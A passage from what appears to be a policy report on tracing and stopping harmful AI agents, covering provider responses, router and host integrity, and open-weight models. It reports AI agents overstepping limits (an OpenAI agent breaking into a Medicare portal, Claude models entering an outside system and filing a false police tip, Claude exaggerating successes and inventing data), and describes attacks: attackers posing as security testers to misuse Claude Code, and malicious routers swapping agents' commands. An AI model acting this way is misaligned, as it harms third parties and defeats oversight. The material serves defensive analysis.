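Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests from the police, websites' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations acting for victims. The provider would verify who was asking, limit how many requests they could make, and record each one for audit. The search would run inside the provider's systems, so the requester wouldn't see the text of unrelated sessions.

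These rules would stop casual misuse, but an approved organisation could still make a dishonest request. For example, a company could put a canary in a confidential document and wait for a journalist's AI assistant to read a leaked copy. It could then falsely report the assistant as a harmful agent and ask which account it belongs to. To prevent this, the provider should require evidence of the harm itself, such as records of the agent's messages or commands, and confirm that the matching session produced them. It should reject the request if the session only read the document.

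The provider also doesn't need to tell a private organisation who the operator is. It can stop the agent, preserve the evidence and report that it has done so. A victim who wants a name can go to the police or the courts. If providers gave names to private organisations, the police could avoid getting a warrant by asking a friendly company to make the request for them.

Existing rules for government requests don't quite fit these searches. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing the content of a user's conversations, except in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. It also requires the request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but someone asking for a canary search doesn't yet know the account. The provider could find and check the account first, then wait for a warrant that names it.

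US courts may limit such searches when the police request them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant. This kind of warrant makes a company look for users who were in a particular area at a particular time. The court held that obtaining people's phone location history from a company is a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). It applied this even to a few hours of location data, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

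A canary search also examines many people's data to find one suspect, and what people tell an AI model can be at least as private as their location. If courts apply the same reasoning, police will probably need a narrow warrant. Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant acceptable because its specific prompt and long answers made a false match highly unlikely. She contrasts it with a demand for everyone who searched for a street address, which could cover party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist. By that standard, police could easily justify searching for an exact code in a private conversation, but not for a few common writing habits that match 150 people.

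OpenAI tells users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Chocron and colleagues want requests kept secret from the operator, which makes sense during an investigation. Afterwards, the provider should tell the people whose accounts it disclosed and those whose sessions its staff read because of a false match.

Providers should also publish how many searches they run, because the number could rise quickly. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn points out that Google received so many warrants for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. If a surge in canary requests led AI companies to stop keeping logs, investigators would have none to search.

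## Acting on abuse

A provider that has linked a harmful agent to an account usually has to decide what to do before it knows who is at fault. The agent may go on doing damage if the provider waits until it is certain, but closing the account immediately may cut off an honest company whose API key was stolen.

### The possible responses

The first five responses in the table restrict the customer and are listed from mildest to most severe. A provider can combine any of them with the last three.

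| Response | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | One credible alarm | An unnecessary email, or a malicious operator who now knows the provider is watching |
| Slow the account down | Unusual speed or volume | Honest work finishes late |
| Block a tool or switch to a weaker model | A session in which particular actions look dangerous | The task fails or the agent does it worse |
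| Suspend the key or account | Several independent signs of serious harm, reviewed by a person unless damage is under way | The operator's agents stop, perhaps halfway through a task |
| Close the account for good | A finished investigation and a chance for the operator to reply | An honest business loses a supplier it may depend on |
| Preserve the logs | A specific suspicion | Private text stays in storage for longer |
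| Notify victims or authorities | Reasonable grounds to think someone is affected | A victim wastes some hours checking; a report to the police may put an innocent person under investigation |
| Share indicators with other providers | Confirmed misuse, and a check that the indicator doesn't belong to a bystander | Other providers repeat the first one's error |

Providers should usually preserve the logs first, because many delete them after 30 days and a warning may prompt a malicious operator to leave. They can notify a possible victim on much weaker evidence than they need to suspend an account, because a false alarm does the recipient little harm.

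### Stopping an agent halfway

Suspending an account can leave an agent's work half done. For example, a provider might suspend the account of an agent that is moving a clinic's bookings to a new system, after it has copied 600 of 1,000 appointments and switched off the old system's reminders. Without a model, the agent can't finish the job or undo it. The clinic may not know which patients will get a reminder, and the provider's logs contain only what the agent program reported. Any other agents waiting for the new bookings will stop or work from an incomplete list.

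The provider can reduce this damage by blocking as little as possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company uses in its own tests. When a model tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking a single call would also work for a customer's agent, but ending the task might cause the harm the provider wants to prevent. The provider could instead refuse new sessions and give existing ones a few minutes, without risky tools, to save their progress and report where they stopped. It should immediately stop any agent that is in the middle of a break-in.

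If a thief is using a copied key, the provider should cancel that key and leave the customer's other keys working. This still breaks whatever product relied on the key, but the customer can issue a new one quickly.

A suspension can also fail because it looks like a technical fault. Routers switch hosts when one stops responding, so a router might send a suspended agent's next request to another company within seconds. Hosts need an error message that identifies a safety suspension, and routers need to stop retrying requests elsewhere when they receive it.

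### Five cases compared

In the first three cases below, outsiders used AI for attacks. In the last two, an AI company was running the agent itself.

| Case | Time to detection | Action | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | Unknown; Anthropic detected it in mid-September, after some break-ins had succeeded | Bans over ten days; notices to victims and authorities | By September 2026, criminals and lone activists were using similar methods |
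| LAMEHUG malware, 2025 | Unknown; Ukraine's cyber response team received reports of suspicious emails on 10 July | Public warning on 17 July | Analysts linked it to APT28, a Russian hacking group |
| Attack tool found by Google, 2026 | Before the planned attack | Google's researchers exposed the tool | Google may have prevented a wide-scale attack |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days later | Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review |
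| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | At most 81 days | Anthropic told the police after 81 days | Police found the tip marked as spam |

In the best-known case, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into steps that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's monitoring caught them only because the activity went on for so long.

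Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. This limits the damage sooner than banning them all at once, but it warns the attackers while they still have other accounts. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to victims' systems on to other teams. Banning a Claude account can't remove that access, so telling the victims probably mattered more than the bans.

A rate limit might have helped too. At its peak the operation made several requests a second, and people spent only minutes approving work that took Claude hours. Slowing the accounts would have removed much of the benefit of using an agent, though the same limit would have inconvenienced honest companies that run many agents at once.

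AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers urge caution because the case has had little independent validation. Their caution seems fair, since Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or malware samples that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it could see only Claude's part, so it may have missed work that people did with other tools. Claude also exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes invented data, although Anthropic says it validated the break-ins it counted.

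The malware LAMEHUG came to light through the people it targeted. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies from compromised accounts, posing as ministry officials. Once on a computer, the program used an Alibaba model served through Hugging Face to write the commands it ran. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists it as the first known malware to use a language model in this way.

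Cancelling the access token in one copy of the malware wouldn't have stopped the attack. In an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the security company Cato Networks estimated that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face tokens. If they spread their traffic evenly, each token would have looked like it belonged to a very light user. A host would do better to search for other tokens sending text similar to a known malicious request.

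Google has evidence that most hosts don't have. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In the case above, Google found an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and believes the attacker used AI to develop the attack. A small host without a security business will have to rely more on tips.

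Providers sometimes see evidence that no victim could. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports. The reports revealed how they were protecting the operation.

### Slow notice when the provider runs the agent

In the Medicare breach, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, local time, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent was operating without the safeguards of a public model. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails released to parliament.

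OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency's inbox for public tips. Staff saw the message 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026).

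Most of the 83 days may have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A notice sent within three days of 12 August would have reached Australia nearly four weeks earlier, but still eight weeks after the breach. Detection therefore needs to be faster as well as notice.

On 18 July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information about a case. The police learned of this on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and confirmed that nobody had forwarded the tip to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The minimal impact was partly luck, because a more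 convincing tip might have got past the spam filter.

Anthropic took even longer to find another of its incidents, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a test in January 2026. It discovered this only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

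In all three incidents the provider was also the operator. It had no customer to question and could read everything the agent had done, yet it took weeks or months to tell the people affected. It also had to decide how quickly to report its own mistake, which gives a company an obvious reason to delay the report by continuing to investigate.

Reporting a customer's agent is less embarrassing for a provider than reporting its own, but the provider may have far fewer records to search. OpenAI and Anthropic could look back several months because they had kept records of their own tests for far longer than the 30 days they normally keep customers' text.

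Providers also have to work out whom to tell about a harmful agent. US providers report child sexual abuse material to one national centre, NCMEC, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. There is no equally obvious place to report harmful agents. Until there is, a short preliminary notice to both the victim and the national cybersecurity agency would be better than a complete account sent to a public inbox.

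### Whether suspended users come back

Someone who already uses two AI providers can lose access to one and carry on with the other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also noticed that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. It added in its 2026 report of the same name that they may use different models at different stages of their work.

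Stolen keys give banned users another way back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. After breaking into companies, they stole the companies' AI keys and moved their own attacks onto them, using one key for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with that of the real owners. These attackers may have used stolen keys more to get free computing and hide their activity than to get around a ban, but they clearly could have continued after one.

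It is hard to estimate from these cases how often banned users return or move to another provider. A provider notices returning users only if they repeat something recognisable, and it can't see those who move to a competitor, so it can't distinguish people who gave up from those who continued undetected. Providers could roughly estimate the rate by comparing encrypted identifiers for accounts they had banned for serious misuse and counting how many appeared at another provider within three months. This would give only a minimum, because it would miss people who changed every identifier.

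Bans can hinder criminals because many apparently can't easily do without commercial models. The news site Security Affairs, summarising Google's findings, reported that most attackers are unable to build their own models and that Xanthorox, sold as a private AI for criminals, actually ran on commercial and open-source tools. An attacker who has to keep replacing accounts also loses time and may leave more evidence.

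Keeping attackers away from the strongest models looks easier than keeping them away from all models. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected, and Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

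### Warning other providers

Providers share information about abuse with each other mostly voluntarily and case by case. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and OpenAI uses the same phrase in its October 2025 update. Anthropic's September 2026 report also lists some *indicators*, details that others can search for, such as attackers' network addresses and storage locations for stolen data.

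Published reports arrive too late to stop some attacks. One criminal group found a way to steal keys from an AI company's testing system, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. A warning within hours could have protected many of them, but a report months later mainly helps researchers. For agents, the most useful warning might include a distinctive passage from the operator's standing instructions, because an operator who changes accounts often reuses the same agent program.

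Privacy law is one obstacle to providers sharing information about abusive customers. European law treats many email and network addresses as personal data, so a provider needs a lawful reason to share them, though preventing fraud can be one. Companies also worry about antitrust law, but US regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement that every provider will ban anyone banned by one of them would be riskier, since it could look like a boycott by competitors.

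The commercial obstacles may be harder to remove. A provider that reports abuse admits that its safeguards let some through, and a competitor that reports nothing can look safer. Detailed warnings may also reveal how the provider detects misuse or which businesses it serves. If an independent body removed providers' names before sharing their reports, that would reduce the harm to their reputations and probably, to a lesser extent, the risk of exposing their methods and customers.

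A provider that receives an indicator through any channel should investigate before acting on it. An attacker may have stolen the customer's key, and if every provider automatically banned the customer, the customer could lose access to all the main models in an afternoon.

### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The company's later figures are sharply higher.

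| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose about eightfold between the two periods, while successful appeals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate, or more willing to admit mistakes. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

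The 42,000 overturned bans are about one in 270 of the total, but most banned users never appealed. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because somebody running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban. The real number of wrongful bans is probably above 42,000 and well below 1.2 million.

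Very few of these bans can have followed an investigation like the one in the espionage case. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so software must have made most of the decisions. By comparison, Anthropic based a detailed study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts banned over a year. The published totals don't separate bans for repeated violations of its usage policy from bans for opening an account from an unsupported country, both of which Anthropic lists as possible reasons. They also don't distinguish a person using a chatbot from a company running agents.

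To appeal, a user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form, and Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can". A company whose agents handle its customers' orders needs an answer within hours, and ideally limited access while it waits, though someone who uses Claude to draft letters may be able to wait longer. The company also needs to know which session caused the ban, so it can check whether an employee, a thief or the agent itself was responsible. Published figures should include how long appeals take, because a wrongful ban of an hour currently counts the same as one of a month.

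## Checking the hosts and routing services themselves

Hosts and routing services can misuse the same access that lets them oversee agents. A company that reads requests to look for abuse can also copy the passwords in them, and a router can change the model's answer before the agent acts on it. An intruder who gets into an honest company's systems may be able to do both.

### How a router can change an agent's actions

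A router decrypts each request to forward it to a host over a second connection. The encryption on that connection proves to the router that the answer came from the host, but the agent gets proof only that the answer came from the router.

A host could close this gap by signing its answers with a code that only the host can produce and anyone can check. The agent program would then refuse to run a command whose signature didn't match. But *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces such a check between the model and the agent. One likely obstacle is that some routers translate answers from one company's format to another's, which would break a signature on the original text. Signatures would help expose resellers that substitute another model, but they wouldn't stop a router from reading passwords.

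Liu and colleagues describe four attacks by a dishonest router. If a model returns `npm install lodash`, as in the earlier example, the router could replace the command with its own, or change only the package name to the nearly identical name of a malicious package. It could make either change only under certain conditions, so that a short test would miss it. It could also leave the answer alone and copy any passwords from the request.

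Tampering also misleads investigators, because the host's logs contain only the harmless command. A router can alter requests too, so the host may record instructions that the operator never sent. When a suspended customer who uses a router denies sending a request, the host should consider this possibility before closing the account.

### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that they registered an account with each, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call the router returned.

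One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen free routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in their requests, and one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Between 18 and 27 of the 428 routers, or about 4% to 6%, did something harmful, depending on how much these groups overlap.

These rates are very weak evidence about established services such as OpenRouter. The researchers bought the paid routers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify, and found the free ones in public online communities. Sellers there can be hard to identify and have little reputation to lose. Each router also counts equally in the rates, whether it has three users or thousands. One dishonest router out of 28 is too few to show whether paid access is safer.

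The tests may have missed some dishonest routers in the sample. One router the tests detected waited for 50 requests before changing anything. Another acted only when an agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval.

An honest router can also pass requests to a dishonest or insecure one. To test this, the researchers set up badly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Strangers found the relays and built them into working routes, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens, and 99 credentials were visible across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without approval, so whoever controlled the relay could probably have run commands on the users' machines. The users had chosen only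 the first router in the chain and could not see the rest.

Popular router software can also be compromised. In March 2026 attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the leading open-source router. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A company that ran its own router to avoid untrustworthy sellers could still have installed one of these versions.

### What tampering does to coding agents

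Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured the effects of a dishonest router. They wrote 400 malicious insertions and used them against four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The router inserted them in four ways, each harder to notice than the last.

| Level | The router's change | What the developer sees |
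|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replaces the whole answer with a malicious command | A command with no explanation |
| 2 | Keeps the answer and adds a command | An accurate explanation of the real work, which doesn't mention the extra command |
| 3 | Adds a command and has a model rewrite the explanation | An explanation that matches the command |
| 4 | Generates a new answer, blending the model's word probabilities from a normal run with those from a run told to include the command | The same as level 3, in wording closer to the model's usual style |

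Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped an attack at any level, so a router would need the subtler attacks only to get past a person or another safeguard. Level 4 may be impractical with many commercial models, because the router needs the model's word probabilities and would probably have to run the model itself.

Fu and colleagues then tried protecting Claude Code with a list of permitted commands and with a second model that reviewed each answer. Both helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attacks. For example, a list that permits package installation may let through the wrong package. The study assumes a dishonest router, so it measures how vulnerable the agents are rather than how often anyone attacks them. The results suggest that customers can't solve the problem alone, which is a good reason for hosts to start signing their answers.

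### Two million prompts with bait

The hosts behind a router can be untrustworthy too. Between July and November 2026, Moore and colleagues at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique canary credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used the link or credentials, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read and which model, router and privacy setting it had gone through.

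KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how the researchers also traced about 2,000 routes. They put a link to an image on their own server in their requests, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router puts the error message from the system behind it inside its own error message, so the researchers could see the chain of systems. Several hundred routes included a system that they couldn't identify.

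Starting in mid-July, attackers stole data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attacker copied every request the researchers sent during a few short windows. Some of the stolen keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, a promise not to store requests afterwards couldn't have protected them. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

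Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and sellers there offered the lowest price and recorded what customers sent. One seller, using a home connection in France, tried to log in to the researchers' servers by typing in passwords from two prompts. A separate router had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

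The researchers also found that a Chinese AI developer's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The developer's systems also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts that resell its models, so choosing an American host did not keep the text away from the developer. Dragos did not name the developer or the three breached hosts.

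### What the companies said

Several companies have since published explanations. The table draws on *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), and the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026).

| Company | Its account of the problem | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | A security monitoring system copied links from forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and opened some of them | Switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs |
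| Together AI | Its own coding agent published a credential, which an outsider used to download stored prompts from June and July | Disclosed the leak on 21 November |
| StreamLake | A scheduling error may have let third parties read or keep requests sent to two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October | Warned its customers |
| Atlas Cloud | It resells MiniMax models | Told customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed |

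Novita and Phala, two other hosts, have also published notices, but these statements don't establish which companies Dragos meant. MiniMax says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opening of the links. Dragos reports that someone posted one of its links in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and infers that the unnamed developer had kept the whole prompt. If that developer was MiniMax, the posted link could have come from its stored list of links rather than a copy of the full prompt. Keeping the links would still have broken a promise to retain nothing.

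MiniMax says the system that broke this promise was a security system. A host that starts monitoring for harmful agents could easily make the same mistake, especially if its security team doesn't know which requests the host has promised not to keep.

Together AI had collected its stored prompts for software testing, with authorisation, and kept them in a private repository. The prompts included five of the researchers' planted credentials. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the prompts. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a separate breach at Fireworks AI, another host, exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service. The breach was Fireworks AI's second security incident.

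### OpenRouter as an enforcer over its hosts

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one host's version of a particular model. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It notified all customers it thought the incidents might have affected, and said hosts would have to provide assurances and pass validation to regain the status.

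A router can discipline its hosts more easily than it can discipline its customers. OpenRouter has millions of customers and may know only an email address for many of them, but it has perhaps a hundred hosts, knows which companies they are and sends them business they want to keep. Removal is also a stronger penalty for a host, which loses all of OpenRouter's customers at once, than for a customer, who can open another account within minutes.

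OpenRouter used this power late. It announced the removals three days after Dragos published its findings and about four months after the earliest breach began. The announcement doesn't say when the removals happened, so OpenRouter may have acted somewhat sooner. But an outside security company made the discovery, and removing a host doesn't retrieve prompts that a thief has already copied.

By 1 December OpenRouter still hadn't named the three hosts or said whether they were the three that Dragos found. Customers who reach the same hosts directly or through another router may therefore not know that they should replace their passwords. OpenRouter says it is encouraging hosts to publish reports. It would do better to require this by contract, and to name any host that has said nothing a few days after fixing the fault.

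OpenRouter is now adapting the researchers' method to keep testing its hosts. Sending one baited prompt an hour to each of 100 hosts would take 2,400 prompts a day. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and $1 per million tokens, that would cost $2.40 a day, though testing every model separately and investigating the results would cost much more. Hourly prompts would catch a theft like the one in October if it lasted more than an hour and the thief tried the keys. The router is also well placed to test hosts because its own prompts arrive under the same account as its customers' prompts and are hard to tell apart from them.

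*Der Preis war nie das Modell* describes zero retention as a promise that neither end of the chain can check without considerable effort. Baited prompts make it fairly easy to catch some hosts breaking the promise, but no number of them can prove that a host is keeping it, because a host that stores every prompt and never uses the secrets in them would pass. OpenRouter can't credibly test itself this way, so large customers or an independent body should also send baited prompts through the routers.

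### Proving what a router runs

Secure hardware offers stronger evidence than a test. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. Xie and colleagues used one to build a router called AEGIS, which works as follows:

1. The router's operator publishes the code that handles customers' text. Anyone can compile it and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
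2. The processor calculates the hash of the code that is actually running and signs a statement containing the hash and the enclave's encryption key. This is the attestation.
3. A small program on the customer's machine checks the signature and the hash. If either is wrong, it doesn't send the text.
4. The enclave decrypts the request. Software outside it chooses an account and supplies the credential, without seeing the text.
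5. The enclave forwards the unaltered text to a host on a list fixed in the published code, and returns the answer unaltered.

All four attacks worked against an ordinary router in the researchers' tests, and AEGIS blocked them all. It added about six milliseconds to each request, so a coding task with 50 requests would take about a third of a second longer, which most customers would not notice.

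An attestation identifies the code but can't show that it is safe, so somebody has to read it. In Xie and colleagues' design, customers have to trust only 851 lines. The researchers planted ten faults and asked two ordinary coding agents to find them; one found eight and the other all ten. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The design assumes that the enclave's hardware is sound and that attackers can't work out the enclave's contents from physical side effects such as power use.

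Sealing the router would have stopped it from secretly forwarding requests to a marketplace, because the published code fixes where the text can go. It wouldn't have prevented the three breaches that Dragos found, which happened at the hosts. Hosts can use enclaves too, but the model-serving software inside is far larger than 851 lines. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including those in the company's confidential mode. Although the enclave kept out the machine's owner, it couldn't protect the text from a faulty program running inside it.

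### What a sealed router can still oversee

A router that can't read requests can't check them for signs of harmful agents. But its operator still sees each customer's key, the chosen model and host, the number of tokens, the timing and whether the request succeeded. The table shows which kinds of oversight this information allows.

| Task | Can a sealed router do it? |
|---|---|
| Check who the customer is | Yes |
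| Limit a customer's speed or spending, or suspend the account | Yes |
| Notice a new account that immediately runs at full speed | Yes |
| Test hosts with baited prompts | Yes, because it writes the prompts itself |
| Help to trace an agent to an account | Partly; it can record the customer, host and time, but the host's reference number for a request may stay inside the enclave |
| Give the host a code that identifies the customer | Only if the published code adds one |
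| Scan requests for signs of harm, or search them for a canary | Only if the scanning software runs inside the enclave |
| Block one dangerous tool call | Only if the enclave's code checks tool calls |

A router can do without most of the lost tasks if it leaves scanning to the hosts, as suggested earlier. The published code should add a customer identifier to each request and pass the host's reference number back to the router's operator. The router could then suspend a customer in response to a host's alert without reading any of the customer's traffic.

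This stops working when the host is sealed as well. NEAR AI, for instance, advertises private models for finding software vulnerabilities, with their refusals removed, and opens them to every account. A legitimate security tester has good reason to keep a client's unpatched flaws confidential, but the service would be just as attractive to a thief, and NEAR AI's staff are not supposed to be able to read the requests of either.

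Scanning inside the enclave, as Tetali proposes, could restore some oversight. The classifier would read the text and release only an alert, and the attestation would let customers confirm this. But the operator would have to add the classifier to the code that customers must trust. Publishing the classifier would also let attackers practise against a copy until they found wording it missed. The operator could instead show it only to independent auditors, who would publish its hash and vouch for what it releases. Customers would then have to trust the auditors, but they would be trusting far fewer people than when every company in the chain can read their text.

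## Dealing with models that users can download

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can check their identity, read the agent's requests or close their account. The last company involved is usually the model hub that supplied the download, and it has no control over that copy once the download finishes.

### What a hub can refuse

Hugging Face decides which models it lists and who may upload them. Its content policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, restricts content designed to damage systems or get into them without permission, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Under the August 2026 version that ConductAtlas captured, Hugging Face can remove a model, disable access to it or suspend the uploader's account. People who believe a model infringes their intellectual property can send a takedown notice.

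Rules like these are easy to apply to a model whose maker advertises it for writing ransomware, but much harder to apply to a general model such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Programmers can use it to find bugs in their own code, but attackers can also use it to exploit bugs in other people's. A hub that banned every model able to generate malicious code would have to ban nearly all the good coding models. In practice, it has to judge the uploader's purpose, which doesn't reliably predict what thousands of downloaders will do.

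People can't review every model uploaded to Hugging Face, which hosts about 3 million public ones. Spending ten minutes on each would take 500,000 hours, a year's work for about 250 people. Hugging Face's software scans files for malware, which protects people who download a model but doesn't show what the model could help them do. It would be more practical to test only the few releases each year that might match the strongest existing models, and to delay listing them until the results were in. A developer could respond by publishing on its own website or on ModelScope, a Chinese hub run by Alibaba, so one hub acting alone would achieve little.

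A model's author can also restrict who downloads it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with the author to request access, and that the author can ask for more details. The author can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not whole organisations, and describes early access to research models as a common use of gating.

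Gating gives the model's author a list of people to contact if the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. As an identity check, it is about as weak as OpenRouter's sign-up, and it has to work every time, because one approved person can pass the files on to everyone else. It is also up to the author, and a company that publishes its weights to win users has little reason to make downloading them harder.

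Licences let a developer forbid particular uses, but the developer has to find the people who break the terms, and the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone who is already breaking into a hospital's network. Licences are more effective against commercial hosts, which can be identified and have assets to lose. A developer could use its licence to require every host to monitor for abuse, much as Anthropic did by contract when it let Amazon offer Fable 5. Several leading developers don't seem interested in setting such terms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "unrestricted".

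### What removal achieves once copies exist

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models of real people, after users had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Payment processors had pressed Civitai to act. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users on the chat service Discord organised to save them. By July they had uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

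Civitai's ban probably still put off some casual users, who may not have known where to find the copies. Removal also stops a hub from recommending a model or running it for visitors. But it doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded, and the notice period gave Civitai's users time to make more. If a model is clearly dangerous, a hub would do better to disable downloads first and hear the uploader's appeal afterwards.

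A hub can block exact copies by comparing the hash of each uploaded file with a list of banned hashes, and hubs could share the list. This would have caught anyone who re-uploaded Civitai's files unchanged, but an uploader could get round it by changing a single parameter.

Removal may work somewhat better on the largest language models. Many of Civitai's models are small add-ons to an image generator, and a hobbyist can keep thousands of them on one drive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Tunguz notes. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it is 1.4 terabytes and would take about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. If a hub removed it within a few hours, there might be few private copies. Hosting companies have much faster connections, though, and the hub would have to persuade each of them to withdraw the model too.

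### How far open-weight models trail

Losing control of downloadable models would matter less if they were much weaker than hosted ones. The usual measure of this gap is the lag, or the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it.

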